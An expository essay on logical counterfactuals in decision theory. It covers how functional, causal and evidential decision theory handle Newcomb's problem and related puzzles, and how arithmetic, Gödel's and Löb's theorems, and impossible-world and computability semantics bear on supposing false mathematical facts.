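# Logical counterfactuals in decision theory and the choice of a reference theory of arithmetic

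## What a counterfactual about mathematics is, and the logic it needs

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if some mathematical fact were different. Such claims arise in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, whenever someone can predict an agent's choice by running or analysing the procedure that produces it. They also belong to mathematical logic, because a claim about what a program returns amounts to a claim about numbers, and what follows from it depends on the axioms used.

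Suppose you have a short program that chooses between two options by returning 1 or 2. It uses no random numbers and has a fixed input. Yesterday a predictor ran a copy of it, saw a 1, and so put money in a box. Today you ask what the predictor would have found if the program had returned 2.

Asking what would have happened if a program had returned 2, when it didn't, differs from asking what would have happened if a train had been late, because the train could have been late. The program and its input determine the output, just as 6288 and 1048 determine their sum. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336, and the sum is the same in every possible world. The antecedent (if-clause) of the question about the program is therefore a false statement of mathematics.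 Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, notes that the standard theories of counterfactuals make all counterpossibles vacuously true. On those theories, "if the program had returned 2, the box would have been empty" and "if the program had returned 2, the box would have been full" are both true, so they don't help anyone choose what to do.

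A false mathematical antecedent is impossible even if nobody knows it is false. Suppose d is the digit of pi at decimal place 10^100, which nobody has computed. You can bet on d, give each of the ten values a probability of one tenth, and work out what you would win if it were 7. If d is in fact 3, you were reasoning about an impossibility. Mathematicians have likewise reasoned about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, although either that supposition or its opposite is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares find such cases somewhat reassuring. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical because people manage to think sensibly about mathematical claims that may well be contradictory. But the reassurance is limited, since someone who reasons about an unsettled conjecture does not know which side is impossible.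 In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) pose the harder problem of how to reason about what would happen if you took action B when you can prove that you will take action A.

Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the antecedent is impossible only if "my algorithm" names one particular function. If the phrase instead means whichever algorithm the agent happens to run, the antecedent is possible, because the agent could easily have run a different algorithm with a different output.

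### Newcomb's problem

The standard setting for these questions is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she left, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that you would take only that box.

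Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it. Given that you take one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so you expect $990,000. Given that you take both, you expect $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an action by what it brings about, and holds fixed whatever the action does not cause. Your choice cannot change what is already in the box, so whatever the probability p that the box is full, taking both leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one. The causal theorist therefore takes both.

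Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, ranks the possible outputs of the mathematical function that your decision process computes. For each output, it considers a hypothetical in which everything that depends on that function changes to match, including the predictor's model of you. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the functional theorist takes one box. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) write that a decision theory should vary the logical output of the algorithm, whereas CDT varies the physical output of the hardware.

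EDT and FDT recommend the same action here, but for different reasons. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the colour of one may be evidence about the colour of the other, but making the Paris calculator green would not have made the Tokyo one green. Their answers to the same sum are linked in a way that their colours are not, and FDT relies only on links of that kind. EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which can be undefined when an agent knows what it will do. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, an agent certain that it will not take both boxes gives taking both boxes probability zero, so the expected payoff conditional on doing so is 0/0.

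FDT avoids the division by zero, but its if-clause then contains a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. Their formal definition takes as given a map of which logical facts affect which others, and they leave open how to draw it.

### Proofs from axioms

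To work out what would follow from a false statement about a program, we must first settle which other statements we may use in the derivation. Logicians write arithmetic in a small language with a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the successor of" (the next number), signs for addition, multiplication and less-than, and the logical terms "not", "and", "for all" and "there is". The number 2 is written SS0. A theory is a set of axioms in this language. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of logic. A theory proves a sentence when some proof from its axioms ends in that sentence.

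Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has a handful of axioms about these symbols. Two of them, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, since S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0. But Q is too weak to prove even that no number is its own successor. Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, shows this by adding one object, Augustus Caesar, to the ordinary numbers. Heck stipulates that Caesar is his own successor, that any sum involving him is Caesar, and that any product involving him is Caesar unless the other factor is 0. Every axiom of Q holds in this enlarged structure, so no proof from those axioms can rule out an object that is its own successor.

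Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It adds to Q the principle of induction, one axiom for each formula φ of the language:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx)) → ∀x φ(x)

Let φ(x) be "x ≠ Sx". Zero is not a successor, so φ(0) holds. Numbers with the same successor are equal, so if Sx were its own successor, x would be too. Hence φ(x) implies φ(Sx). By induction, PA proves that no number is its own successor, which rules out Caesar.

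Although Q is weak, it proves every true sentence of the form "there is a number such that ...", where a finite check settles whether a given number fits. Logicians call these Σ1 sentences, and they are the ones that matter most for programs. "This program halts and returns 1" is a Σ1 sentence because a single number can encode the complete record of a run. If your program returns 1, then Q proves that it does and refutes the claim that it returns 2. Likewise, Q proves the correct value of d and refutes the other nine, although the proof may be far too long to write down. PA and stronger theories give the same answers and also prove more general statements. Q proves 0 + n = n for each particular number n, but proving the single statement that 0 + x = x for all x requires induction.

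### Consistent, sound, complete, decidable

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Q together with "some number is its own successor" is consistent, as the Caesar example shows, but it is unsound because no ordinary number is its own successor.

If a program returns 1, adding the axiom "the program returns 2" to Q makes the theory inconsistent, because Q refutes that axiom. Although some false statements can be added to a theory of arithmetic without contradiction, a false statement about the output of a program that halts never can. This is why one cannot evaluate a logical counterfactual just by adding its antecedent to PA and reading off the theorems.

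A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, is complete. It is also decidable, meaning an algorithm can tell whether the theory proves any given sentence. But its language cannot describe the runs of programs in general. True arithmetic is the set of all sentences true of the ordinary numbers in the language with both addition and multiplication. It is sound and complete by definition, because each sentence is either true or false of those numbers. But no algorithm can recognise the members of any set of axioms that yields exactly its theorems.

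Completeness leads to decidability when an algorithm can recognise the axioms: generate every proof in turn, and wait for the sentence or its negation to appear. True arithmetic gets no help from this recipe. (Logicians also call a single sentence undecidable when a theory neither proves nor refutes it. "Independent" is the safer word for that.)

### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The ordinary numbers are the standard model of PA. The structure containing Caesar is a model of Q but not of PA, though PA has nonstandard models too. The online dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* works out what they must look like. Suppose a model contains a number w greater than every ordinary number. Then w has endless successors and predecessors, which form a chain ordered like the positive and negative integers. The number w +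 w lies beyond that whole chain. Half of w, rounded down if necessary, lies before the chain but is still greater than every ordinary number. Continuing this argument gives at least one chain for every rational number and never leads to a contradiction.

Induction fails to remove these chains because PA has an induction axiom only for properties that a formula can express, and no formula is true of exactly the ordinary numbers. An induction axiom covering all collections of numbers would remove them, but PA cannot state one because its variables range only over individual numbers.

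A program that runs forever may count as halting in a nonstandard model, at a step whose number is nonstandard. But a program that really halts at step 97 halts at step 97 in every model, with the same output, because every model contains 97. So if your program actually halts and returns something other than 2, there is no nonstandard model in which it returns 2.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

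Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them, and a theory of numbers can then express facts about proofs. Write □S for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "PA proves S". The diagonal lemma supplies sentences that refer, in effect, to themselves. For any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ A(the code number of D).

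When A is "x is the code of a sentence that PA does not prove", the lemma gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against taking G to mean that G is unprovable, since the lemma guarantees only that G and ¬□G have the same truth value. A companion result for programs, Kleene's recursion theorem, provides programs that contain an accurate description of their own code, which is how the agents in this literature refer to themselves.

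Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows quickly if we assume that PA is sound. If PA proved G, then G would be false, and a sound theory proves no falsehoods. So PA does not prove G, which means that G is true and that PA does not refute it either. Rosser showed in 1936 that assuming consistency is enough, and the theorem covers every consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. Adding G to PA as an axiom produces a theory with another sentence it can neither prove nor refute. Some unprovable truths are not artificial. For example, PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that every number sequence of a certain simple kind eventually reaches 0.

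The same trick shows that no consistent theory containing Q is decidable. Suppose an algorithm could tell which sentences are theorems of such a theory. Then some formula B would express theoremhood inside the theory, which would prove B of every theorem and ¬B of every other sentence. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence H that is provably equivalent to "B does not hold of H". If H is a theorem, the theory proves B of H, and hence ¬H, so it is inconsistent. If H is not a theorem, the theory proves ¬B of H, and hence H, so H is a theorem after all. The argument doesn't use a list of axioms, so it applies to true arithmetic as well as to PA.

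The arithmetical sentence Con(PA), defined as ¬□(0 = 1), states that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) unless PA is inconsistent. So, assuming PA is consistent, adding Con(PA) as an axiom gives a strictly stronger theory, PA+1 for short. Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA instead gives a consistent theory, although the added axiom is false.

Löb's theorem answers a related question. Anyone who trusts PA will accept "if PA proves S, then S", whatever S may be. For which sentences does PA itself prove this? Löb's answer, from 1955, is that it does so only for those it proves anyway:

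if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

This follows from the second theorem. Suppose PA proves □S → S. Then PA with ¬S as an extra axiom proves ¬□S, the statement that S has no proof in PA. This is equivalent to the statement that PA with ¬S is consistent. So PA with ¬S proves its own consistency, and by the second theorem it must be inconsistent. Hence PA proves S.

The digit of pi shows how odd the result is. Suppose again that d is 3. The implication "if PA proves that d is 7, then d is 7" is true because PA does not prove that d is 7. But PA cannot prove the implication, since by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that d is 7. The same theorem causes worse problems for an agent that acts on what PA proves about its own actions.

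### Varying one fact

Suppose we ask what would be true if 6288 + 1048 were 7337 and the rest of arithmetic stayed the same. The axioms of Q still give 7336, so 7336 = 7337. Numbers with the same successor are equal, and applying that axiom 7336 times reduces the equation to 0 = 1. This contradicts the axiom that 0 is not a successor, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. So we have to give up some of arithmetic. If we exempt only this sum from the rules of addition, the rule x + Sy = S(x + y) makes 6288 + 1049 equal to 7338, and we have to decide whether to exempt that sum too. We also have to decide whether 1048 + 6288 becomes 7337 as well, and the axioms give no natural point at which to stop making such changes.

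People have firm opinions about some counterfactuals about mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example that if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. This conditional would seem just as right after a proof that P ≠ NP. Logic alone cannot distinguish it from conditionals that draw other conclusions from P = NP, because a refuted antecedent implies every consequence.

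Counterfactuals about programs become hard to judge sooner. If your program had returned 2, an exact copy run by the predictor should have returned 2 as well, and the $1,000 in the transparent box should still be there. It is less clear what would have happened to a program in another language that computes the same function by a different method. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time, algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and agents who rely on an imperfect model of it. A decision theory built on logical counterfactuals needs a general rule for which mathematical facts stay fixed when one is varied, but Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that such a rule exists, or even that the question is meaningful.

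## Deciding whether a decision theory needs such counterfactuals

Nobody has a general rule for what stays fixed when a mathematical fact varies, so a decision theory that never requires varying one would be convenient. Whether FDT can be such a theory depends on exactly what an agent must suppose when using it.

### The three formulas

Kocurek describes a decision situation Δ by the states s that the world might be in, the agent's probabilities P for them, the available options, and a value V(a, s) for taking option a in state s. In Newcomb's problem the states are "box full" and "box empty". The three theories then compute the expected utility of a as follows:

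EDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · V(a, s)

CDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ a) · V(a, s)

FDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) · V(a, s)

The single bar denotes ordinary conditional probability, the probability of s given that the agent does a. The double bar denotes supposing something rather than learning it, so P(s ‖ a) is the probability that s would hold if the agent were to do a. In the third formula, δ is a function that represents the agent's decision algorithm by taking a situation and an option and returning a score, and "argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a" means that a gets the highest score. The CDT and FDT formulas differ only in that in CDT, we suppose that the agent does a, while in FDT, we suppose that the agent's algorithm ranks a first.

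A second standard puzzle shows the effect of this change. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them a fatal cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer worth $1,000,000, and they give people with the lesion a 99% chance of cancer and everyone else a 1% chance. If exactly the people with the lesion smoke, the EDT formula gives $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining, the same figures as for two boxes and one box in Newcomb's problem, so EDT recommends abstaining. The lesion depends neither on the act nor on what the algorithm returns, so the CDT and FDT formulas use the same chance of cancer for both acts and add $1,000 for smoking. FDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does, although it agrees with EDT on taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

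But the supposition that yields both answers can also be impossible, because which option δ ranks first in Δ is a mathematical fact. An agent with two options has to evaluate the third formula once for each, so one of its two suppositions is a counterpossible. The agent may not know which one until it has finished, and by then it has used a probability that nobody has defined.

Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) acknowledge that it needs a better account of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch an operator named "true", which would take a logical sentence and return the agent's probabilities for the scenario in which that sentence holds, but they say it isn't clear how to define one. They instead assume that a graph of logical dependence is given, and describe inferring such a graph from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Levinstein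 and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likewise say that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles to succeed.

### What "my algorithm" refers to

Suppose 7 won yesterday's lottery. "The winning number might have been even" is true if it means that another number might have won, and false if it means that 7 might have been even. Philosophers call the first reading, about whatever fits the description, *de dicto*, and the second, about 7 itself, *de re*. "My algorithm might have ranked two-boxing first" has the same two readings. Kocurek writes δ for the function the agent actually uses, and δ̂ for whichever function the agent uses in each possible world. Replacing δ with δ̂ makes the supposition in the third formula possible.

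Kocurek argues that this version still gives the answers FDT's advocates want. If you had run an algorithm that ranked two-boxing first, a predictor who studied you would have noticed and left the box empty. In the smoking lesion problem, running a different algorithm would not have changed whether you had the lesion, so you should still smoke. Wolfgang Schwarz had made a similar suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), his published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He asks why the agent shouldn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary contingent proposition.

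Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, does a calculation of this kind for Newcomb's problem. The model treats the decision theory a person follows as another cause, which may affect the prediction. Let x be the small sum and z the large one, and let e be the amount by which following CDT rather than EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. A population that follows CDT ends up richer than one that follows EDT exactly when e < x/z. With the usual sums, x/z is one in a thousand. If the predictor can detect the theory and is right 99% of the time, e is 0.98 and EDT does better. If she goes only by age and education, changing someone's theory doesn't change her prediction, so e is 0 and CDT does better. The calculation doesn't require supposing anything impossible. However, Sjölander is asking which theory a policy-maker should promote,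 which is a different question from the one facing an agent in front of two boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant like this and rejected it. In it, the agent runs a function d, which calculates how well the agent would do running each of several other functions f and then returns the output of the best one. They object that the predictor predicts d, so to keep the prediction consistent with the action, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f, which is again a counterpossible. The objection seems right for anything that computes d regardless of what the agent runs, but wrong for a predictor who examines the agent in front of her, because she would have examined f if the agent had been running f.

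### Counterfactual Robustness

Kocurek also identifies the condition under which the *de dicto* reading gives no relief. An agent satisfies Counterfactual Robustness if

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1.

In words, the agent is certain that it would still have its actual algorithm if its algorithm, whichever that is, ranked a first, and also if this particular function ranked a first.

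Given some modest assumptions, the two readings are then equivalent. If the agent supposes that δ̂ ranks a first, it is also certain that δ ranks a first, because by Robustness it is certain that δ̂ is δ. The same argument works in the other direction. Kocurek assumes that when two suppositions each make the other certain, they give every further statement the same probability. The two versions of the third formula therefore agree, and the agent is again supposing something impossible.

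Few people satisfy the condition, since we can't inspect our own decision-making and don't know which function describes it. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned their algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of one theory that they are certain they would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent with access to its own source code is a more natural candidate, and FDT was developed with such agents in mind.

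Robustness requires an agent not only to know its source code but also to be certain that it would have had the same code if it had chosen differently. An agent may know that its code is A and still think that its code would have been different if it had acted otherwise. Kocurek notes that Robustness conflicts with a principle, accepted by some philosophers, that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. When an agent that satisfies Robustness considers acting otherwise, it imagines its own program returning an impossible output rather than imagining that it had a different program.

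### Whether there is a fact to get right

A designer who still wants the *de re* reading faces Schwarz's objection that we have no good model of supposing an impossible proposition. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. By that standard, as on the usual theories of counterfactuals, anything would be true if FDT recommended two-boxing, even that the opaque box contained a round square. Schwarz also doubts that the numbers left after such a supposition would still obey the axioms of probability. It is also unclear how much else the supposition changes. Suppose the function returns B in this problem and B′ in some unrelated one. If supposing that it returns A here also changes what it returns there, you may choose A because of what you would gain by acting differently in the other problem.

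The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, goes further and argues that such questions have no answers. A realistic predictor runs a different program from yours that reliably gives the same results. If your program had, impossibly, returned "two boxes", what would hers have returned? Each output is a mathematical fact, and Bentham's Bulldog finds nothing that could determine how one would change with the other. FDT would then give no recommendation even in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor ran an exact copy of your program.

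An obvious repair is to ask what you would expect her program to return if you learned that yours returned "two boxes". The essay argues that this turns FDT back into a kind of EDT. Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take two boxes, and the predictor only checks for the gene. Learning that your algorithm takes one box is evidence that you lack the gene, so the repaired theory recommends one box, although your choice has no influence on the gene and FDT is supposed to recommend two. Counting only evidence about other algorithms does not help, because the smoking problem can be changed so that an algorithm checks for the lesion and then damages the health of those who have it. Learning that your own algorithm abstains is then evidence that the other algorithm will not damage your health, so the theory recommends not smoking.

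The essay also discusses an example from the philosopher William MacAskill. Two calculators are identical except that the second, made abroad, prints a minus sign before positive numbers and omits it before negative ones. Do they run the same algorithm? If they don't, a trivial change of notation could break the link between an agent and its predictor.

A defender of FDT can answer that nobody needs to decide this, because what matters is whether one can infer one output from the other. Suppose two prisoners, one in a red room and one in a blue room, run the same program in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. If the program treats the colours alike, we can turn a complete record of it deciding to cooperate in the red room into a valid record of it cooperating in the blue room by exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout. Translation between the two languages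 never changes what a program does, so if one prisoner cooperates, the other does too. The calculators are linked in the same way, since one can infer what either will show from the other's display. This is a good answer to the puzzle about notation, but it doesn't resolve Schwarz's worry, because an agent that can also prove that it will cooperate can derive anything from the supposition that it defects. Such an agent needs some restriction on which proofs count.

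Another common reply is that causal theories are no better off. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework evaluates an action by an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Critics of FDT rarely explain interventions without already relying on causation. Schwarz also sees difficulties with interventions. In *Interventionist Decision Theory without Interventions*, he imagines that one-boxing can result either from the agent's disposition or from random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles. The fluctuations technically count as interventions because they break the correlation between disposition and act. The formula for evaluating the act then evaluates a muscle spasm that the agent cannot control.

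Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT should be allowed a logical graph as an input, since CDT takes a causal one. The comparison is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. You can hold back a train and see who arrives late, but you can't make a function return a different value, because if you edit the program you are testing a different function.

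Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse CDT of supposing impossibilities itself, since it changes the action while leaving the agent's decision function alone. The online essay *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly objects that the causal theorist imagines someone who is the kind of person to defect until the moment of choice, and who then magically cooperates. Schwarz disagrees. He thinks that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we also imagine that your decision function recommends one box, and that the versions of CDT due to David Lewis and James Joyce need nothing impossible. Schwarz seems right about people, because nothing forces us to hold a person's decision function fixed. The accusation is fair only against an agent that holds its decision function fixed, as Robustness requires.

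Kocurek grants that there is arguably no universal graph or ordering of worlds that works in every case, and suggests building one for each application. Artificial agents might even learn by trial and error which graphs lead to the best outcomes for them. Kocurek thus concedes much of what the critics say about facts, but disputes that a usable decision theory needs those facts first. This will reassure an engineer more than someone who wants FDT as an account of rational choice.

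### Two ways to do without

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) starts with a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. Saying that the robot could have taken action Y instead would require a world in which A returns Y. Such a world is incoherent, so Taylor looks for other ways to describe the robot's choice.

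Counterfactual nonrealism, as Taylor calls it, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, and it can look for statements of the form "if I take Y, I get 10" that it knows to be true. These are material conditionals, which are false only when the if-part is true and the rest is false. The robot can use them to choose, but once it knows that it took X, every conditional that begins "if I took Y" is true, whatever follows. It can then no longer use them to judge its choice, and an observer with more computing power never could. A robot that becomes certain too early that it will take X can also infer that Y would be a disaster, and take X for that reason. Taylor adds that an agent that chooses this way may, after seeing how a coin fell, refuse to make a payment that it would earlier have wanted itself to make.

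Taylor came to prefer the other proposal, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a function from everything an agent might observe to what it would then do, and source code is one way of implementing a policy. The same code can't implement two policies, so if the robot had taken Y after reading its code, the code it read would have been some other program, B, instead of A. This is coherent, and it amounts to rejecting Counterfactual Robustness for an agent that knows its own code perfectly.

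The drawback is that what the robot saw earlier now depends on what it does later. If its code had been B, its programmers must have written B, and something earlier must have led them to write it. Nothing determines which program B is, either. A critic in the discussion under the post imagines an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left path worth 10 and a right path worth 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps such code mostly exists in strange worlds, where this game hardly ever comes up and the right path is probably worth 100. The agent might then keep going right, even though the right path is worth only 5 in its own world.

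Taylor accepts that such worlds may be strange, but thinks it is stranger to suppose that a program that always picks the better path picks the worse one. Taylor also compares the case to the smoking lesion and expects policy-dependent source code to have a lot in common with EDT. That is a serious problem for anyone who adopted FDT to avoid EDT's answer about smoking. One commenter suggests a tidier choice of B, a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agrees that this is one way to carry out the proposal. It specifies which program to imagine, but someone must still have had a reason to write the exception.

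### Which agents and problems force the question

A designer can often avoid logical counterfactuals by approaching the problem as an outside observer. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* separates external problems, in which an observer asks which decision would do best, from reflective ones, in which an agent with full knowledge of its own code asks what to do. In an external problem, you can compare several programs by putting each one in the situation and seeing how it does. Each program returns its actual output, so you never have to suppose anything false.

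For an agent inside the problem, the same essay recommends erasure, which means setting aside facts about itself until more than one choice is consistent with what remains. This works if those facts don't affect the payoff, but sometimes they do. Suppose taking one box leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both leads to a later choice between nothing and $10 million. Taking both is far better for an agent that will pick the $10 million, but an agent that has set aside its preference for more money can't tell what it would pick. The essay's remedy is to choose one policy that covers all three decisions.

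Whether a decision problem requires logical counterfactuals depends on what else varies with the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares show that all three formulas agree when the only things correlated with the act are its effects, so the CDT formula is enough there. If a predictor has examined the agent, it is enough to ask what she would have found if the agent had been different. The hard case is a duplicate that was not derived from the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two prisoners who reason identically. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that the two are robots whose makers, on opposite sides of the universe, happened to write the same program. If one robot had contained a different program, the other would not have changed. A robot that compares the programs it could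 have contained will therefore find defection $1,000 better whatever the other robot does, and if both reason this way, each gets $1,000. If the makers had copied the program from a common source, we could suppose that the source was different without supposing any change in mathematics. Without a common source, we can argue for cooperating only by supposing that the function both robots compute returns a different output.

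The question also arises without a predictor or duplicate. Suppose a robot has read its own code and must choose between $5 and $10. Once it has worked out that its program takes the $10, it can consistently suppose that it takes the $5 only if it allows that its program might have been different. Its designer must either allow this and specify which other program the robot should imagine, or hold the code fixed and use logical counterfactuals.

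## Choosing what the conditional means and what it holds fixed

An agent that holds its code fixed needs a meaning for "if this program had returned 2" when the program returns 1. The standard account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If φ had been the case, ψ would have been the case" is true when ψ holds in every possible world that makes φ true and is similar enough to ours. If no possible world makes φ true, there is no counterexample, so the conditional is true whatever ψ is, just as "Every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true because there are no unicorns in the room.

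### What trivial truth does to a choice

The formula for FDT needs P(s ‖ φ), the probability of a state s on the supposition φ. For simplicity, Kocurek reads this as the agent's probability for the counterfactual "if φ were the case, s would be the case". Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that its algorithm takes one box. Taking both is then an impossible supposition, so under the standard account of counterfactuals the agent gives probability 1, on that supposition, both to finding the box full and to finding it empty. The formula therefore values two-boxing at $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, and one-boxing at $990,000. For an agent certain that it takes both boxes, the formula gives $11,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so in both cases it ranks the option the agent does not take highest.

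The standard account also lets us exchange antecedents that hold in the same possible worlds. Neither "Your program returns 2" nor "0 = 1" holds in any possible world, so the account can't distinguish supposing one from supposing the other.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the account anyway. He compares resistance to it with logicians' long refusal to accept that a universal claim about nothing is true, which he thinks held logic back for centuries. In his view, we judge some counterpossibles false only because we apply rules of thumb that fail for impossible antecedents. An argument in his style would start from the premise that "your program returns 2" holds in the same possible worlds as "your program returns 2 and does not return 2". We have no firm opinion about what would follow from the explicit contradiction, so we shouldn't trust our opinion about the simpler supposition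 either. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, answers an argument of this form by pointing out that replacing one supposition with the other is legitimate only if counterfactuals can't distinguish between impossibilities, which is the question in dispute.

### Worlds where mathematics is different

The most direct repair adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and keeps the rest of the account. An impossible world can be as simple as a list of sentences that includes "this program returns 2" and leaves out some of the consequences. Lewis and Stalnaker objected that if "not p" is true at a world, then p is not true there, so we contradict ourselves when we say that both are true at the same world. But this assumes that "not" works the same way inside the world as outside it, which doesn't have to be so for a list of sentences. *Two Attempts* and the other decision-theoretic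 papers could allow such lists without losing anything. An online essay, *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, remarks that counterpossible implications are not that hard to model.

Ranking the impossible worlds is much harder. Suppose your program returns 1 and the predictor ran an exact copy. In one impossible world, your program returns 2 and the copy still returns 1. In another, both return 2. If similarity means changing as few facts as possible, the world where only your program's output changes is closer to ours. The box is still full there, so you should take both boxes, as CDT advises. If similarity means keeping the principle that identical programs give identical outputs, the world where both return 2 is closer. The box is empty there, so you should take one box. Impossible worlds therefore give the conditional a meaning, but choosing how to rank them already means choosing between the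 two decision theories.

### A semantics from computability theory

In one part of mathematics the ranking comes ready-made. Computability theory studies which problems an algorithm can decide, and Jenny considers three that no algorithm can. The validity problem asks which sentences of predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", are true purely because of their logical form. The halting problem asks which programs eventually stop. Arithmetical truth asks which sentences belong to true arithmetic. Now compare two conditionals:

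- If the validity problem were decidable by an algorithm, the halting problem would be too.
- If the validity problem were decidable by an algorithm, arithmetical truth would be too.

Jenny counts as true the conditional "If there were an algorithm for deciding validity, there would be one for deciding halting", and as false the same conditional with arithmetical truth in place of halting. For any program, one can write a sentence of logic that is valid exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that decides validity would also decide halting. Answers about validity do not yield answers about arithmetical truth in any such way. Both conditionals have an impossible antecedent, because Jenny argues that algorithms, like numbers, are abstract objects that exist necessarily or not at all, so if there is no algorithm for validity, there could not have been one.

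Each of his "worlds" is a collection of problems that count as decidable there. A collection that contains a problem also contains every problem one could solve given the answers to it. If it contains two problems, it also contains the problem of answering both sorts of question. These collections are ideals on the Turing degrees, which sort problems by difficulty. The actual world is the smallest collection, which contains only the problems that algorithms really decide, and a collection is further away the more it adds. The smallest collection that contains the validity problem determines whether the two conditionals are true. It contains the halting problem but not arithmetical truth.

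The semantics varies only which problems count as decidable, and holds fixed which problems one could solve with the answers to which others. Classical logic holds at every world, so any conditional that supposes "φ and not φ" is still trivially true. A conditional and its opposite can also both be false. For some undecidable problems A and B, answers to either would not help with the other. "If A or B were decidable, B would be decidable" is then false, because A is decidable but B is not in one of the nearest worlds. "If A or B were decidable, B would not be" is also false, because B is decidable in another of the nearest worlds. An agent that used the probabilities of these counterfactuals in the FDT formula would give both outcomes probability zero.

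A defender of the standard account can say that the specialists mean something else by their conditionals. Jenny considers seven suggestions, one of which is that they are material conditionals. A true material conditional stays true when its antecedent is strengthened, but the specialists' conditionals can become false. For example, "If validity were decidable, halting would be decidable but arithmetical truth would not" is true, but it becomes false if the antecedent is changed to "If validity and arithmetical truth were decidable."

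Or perhaps they are talking about machines that different laws of nature would allow. A Zeus machine does its first step in a minute, the next in half a minute and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could decide any problem whose positive cases an ordinary computer could list given unlimited time. Some pairs of such problems are independent in the way A and B are, so laws that allowed a machine for A would presumably also allow one for B, even though an algorithm for A would not give one for B.

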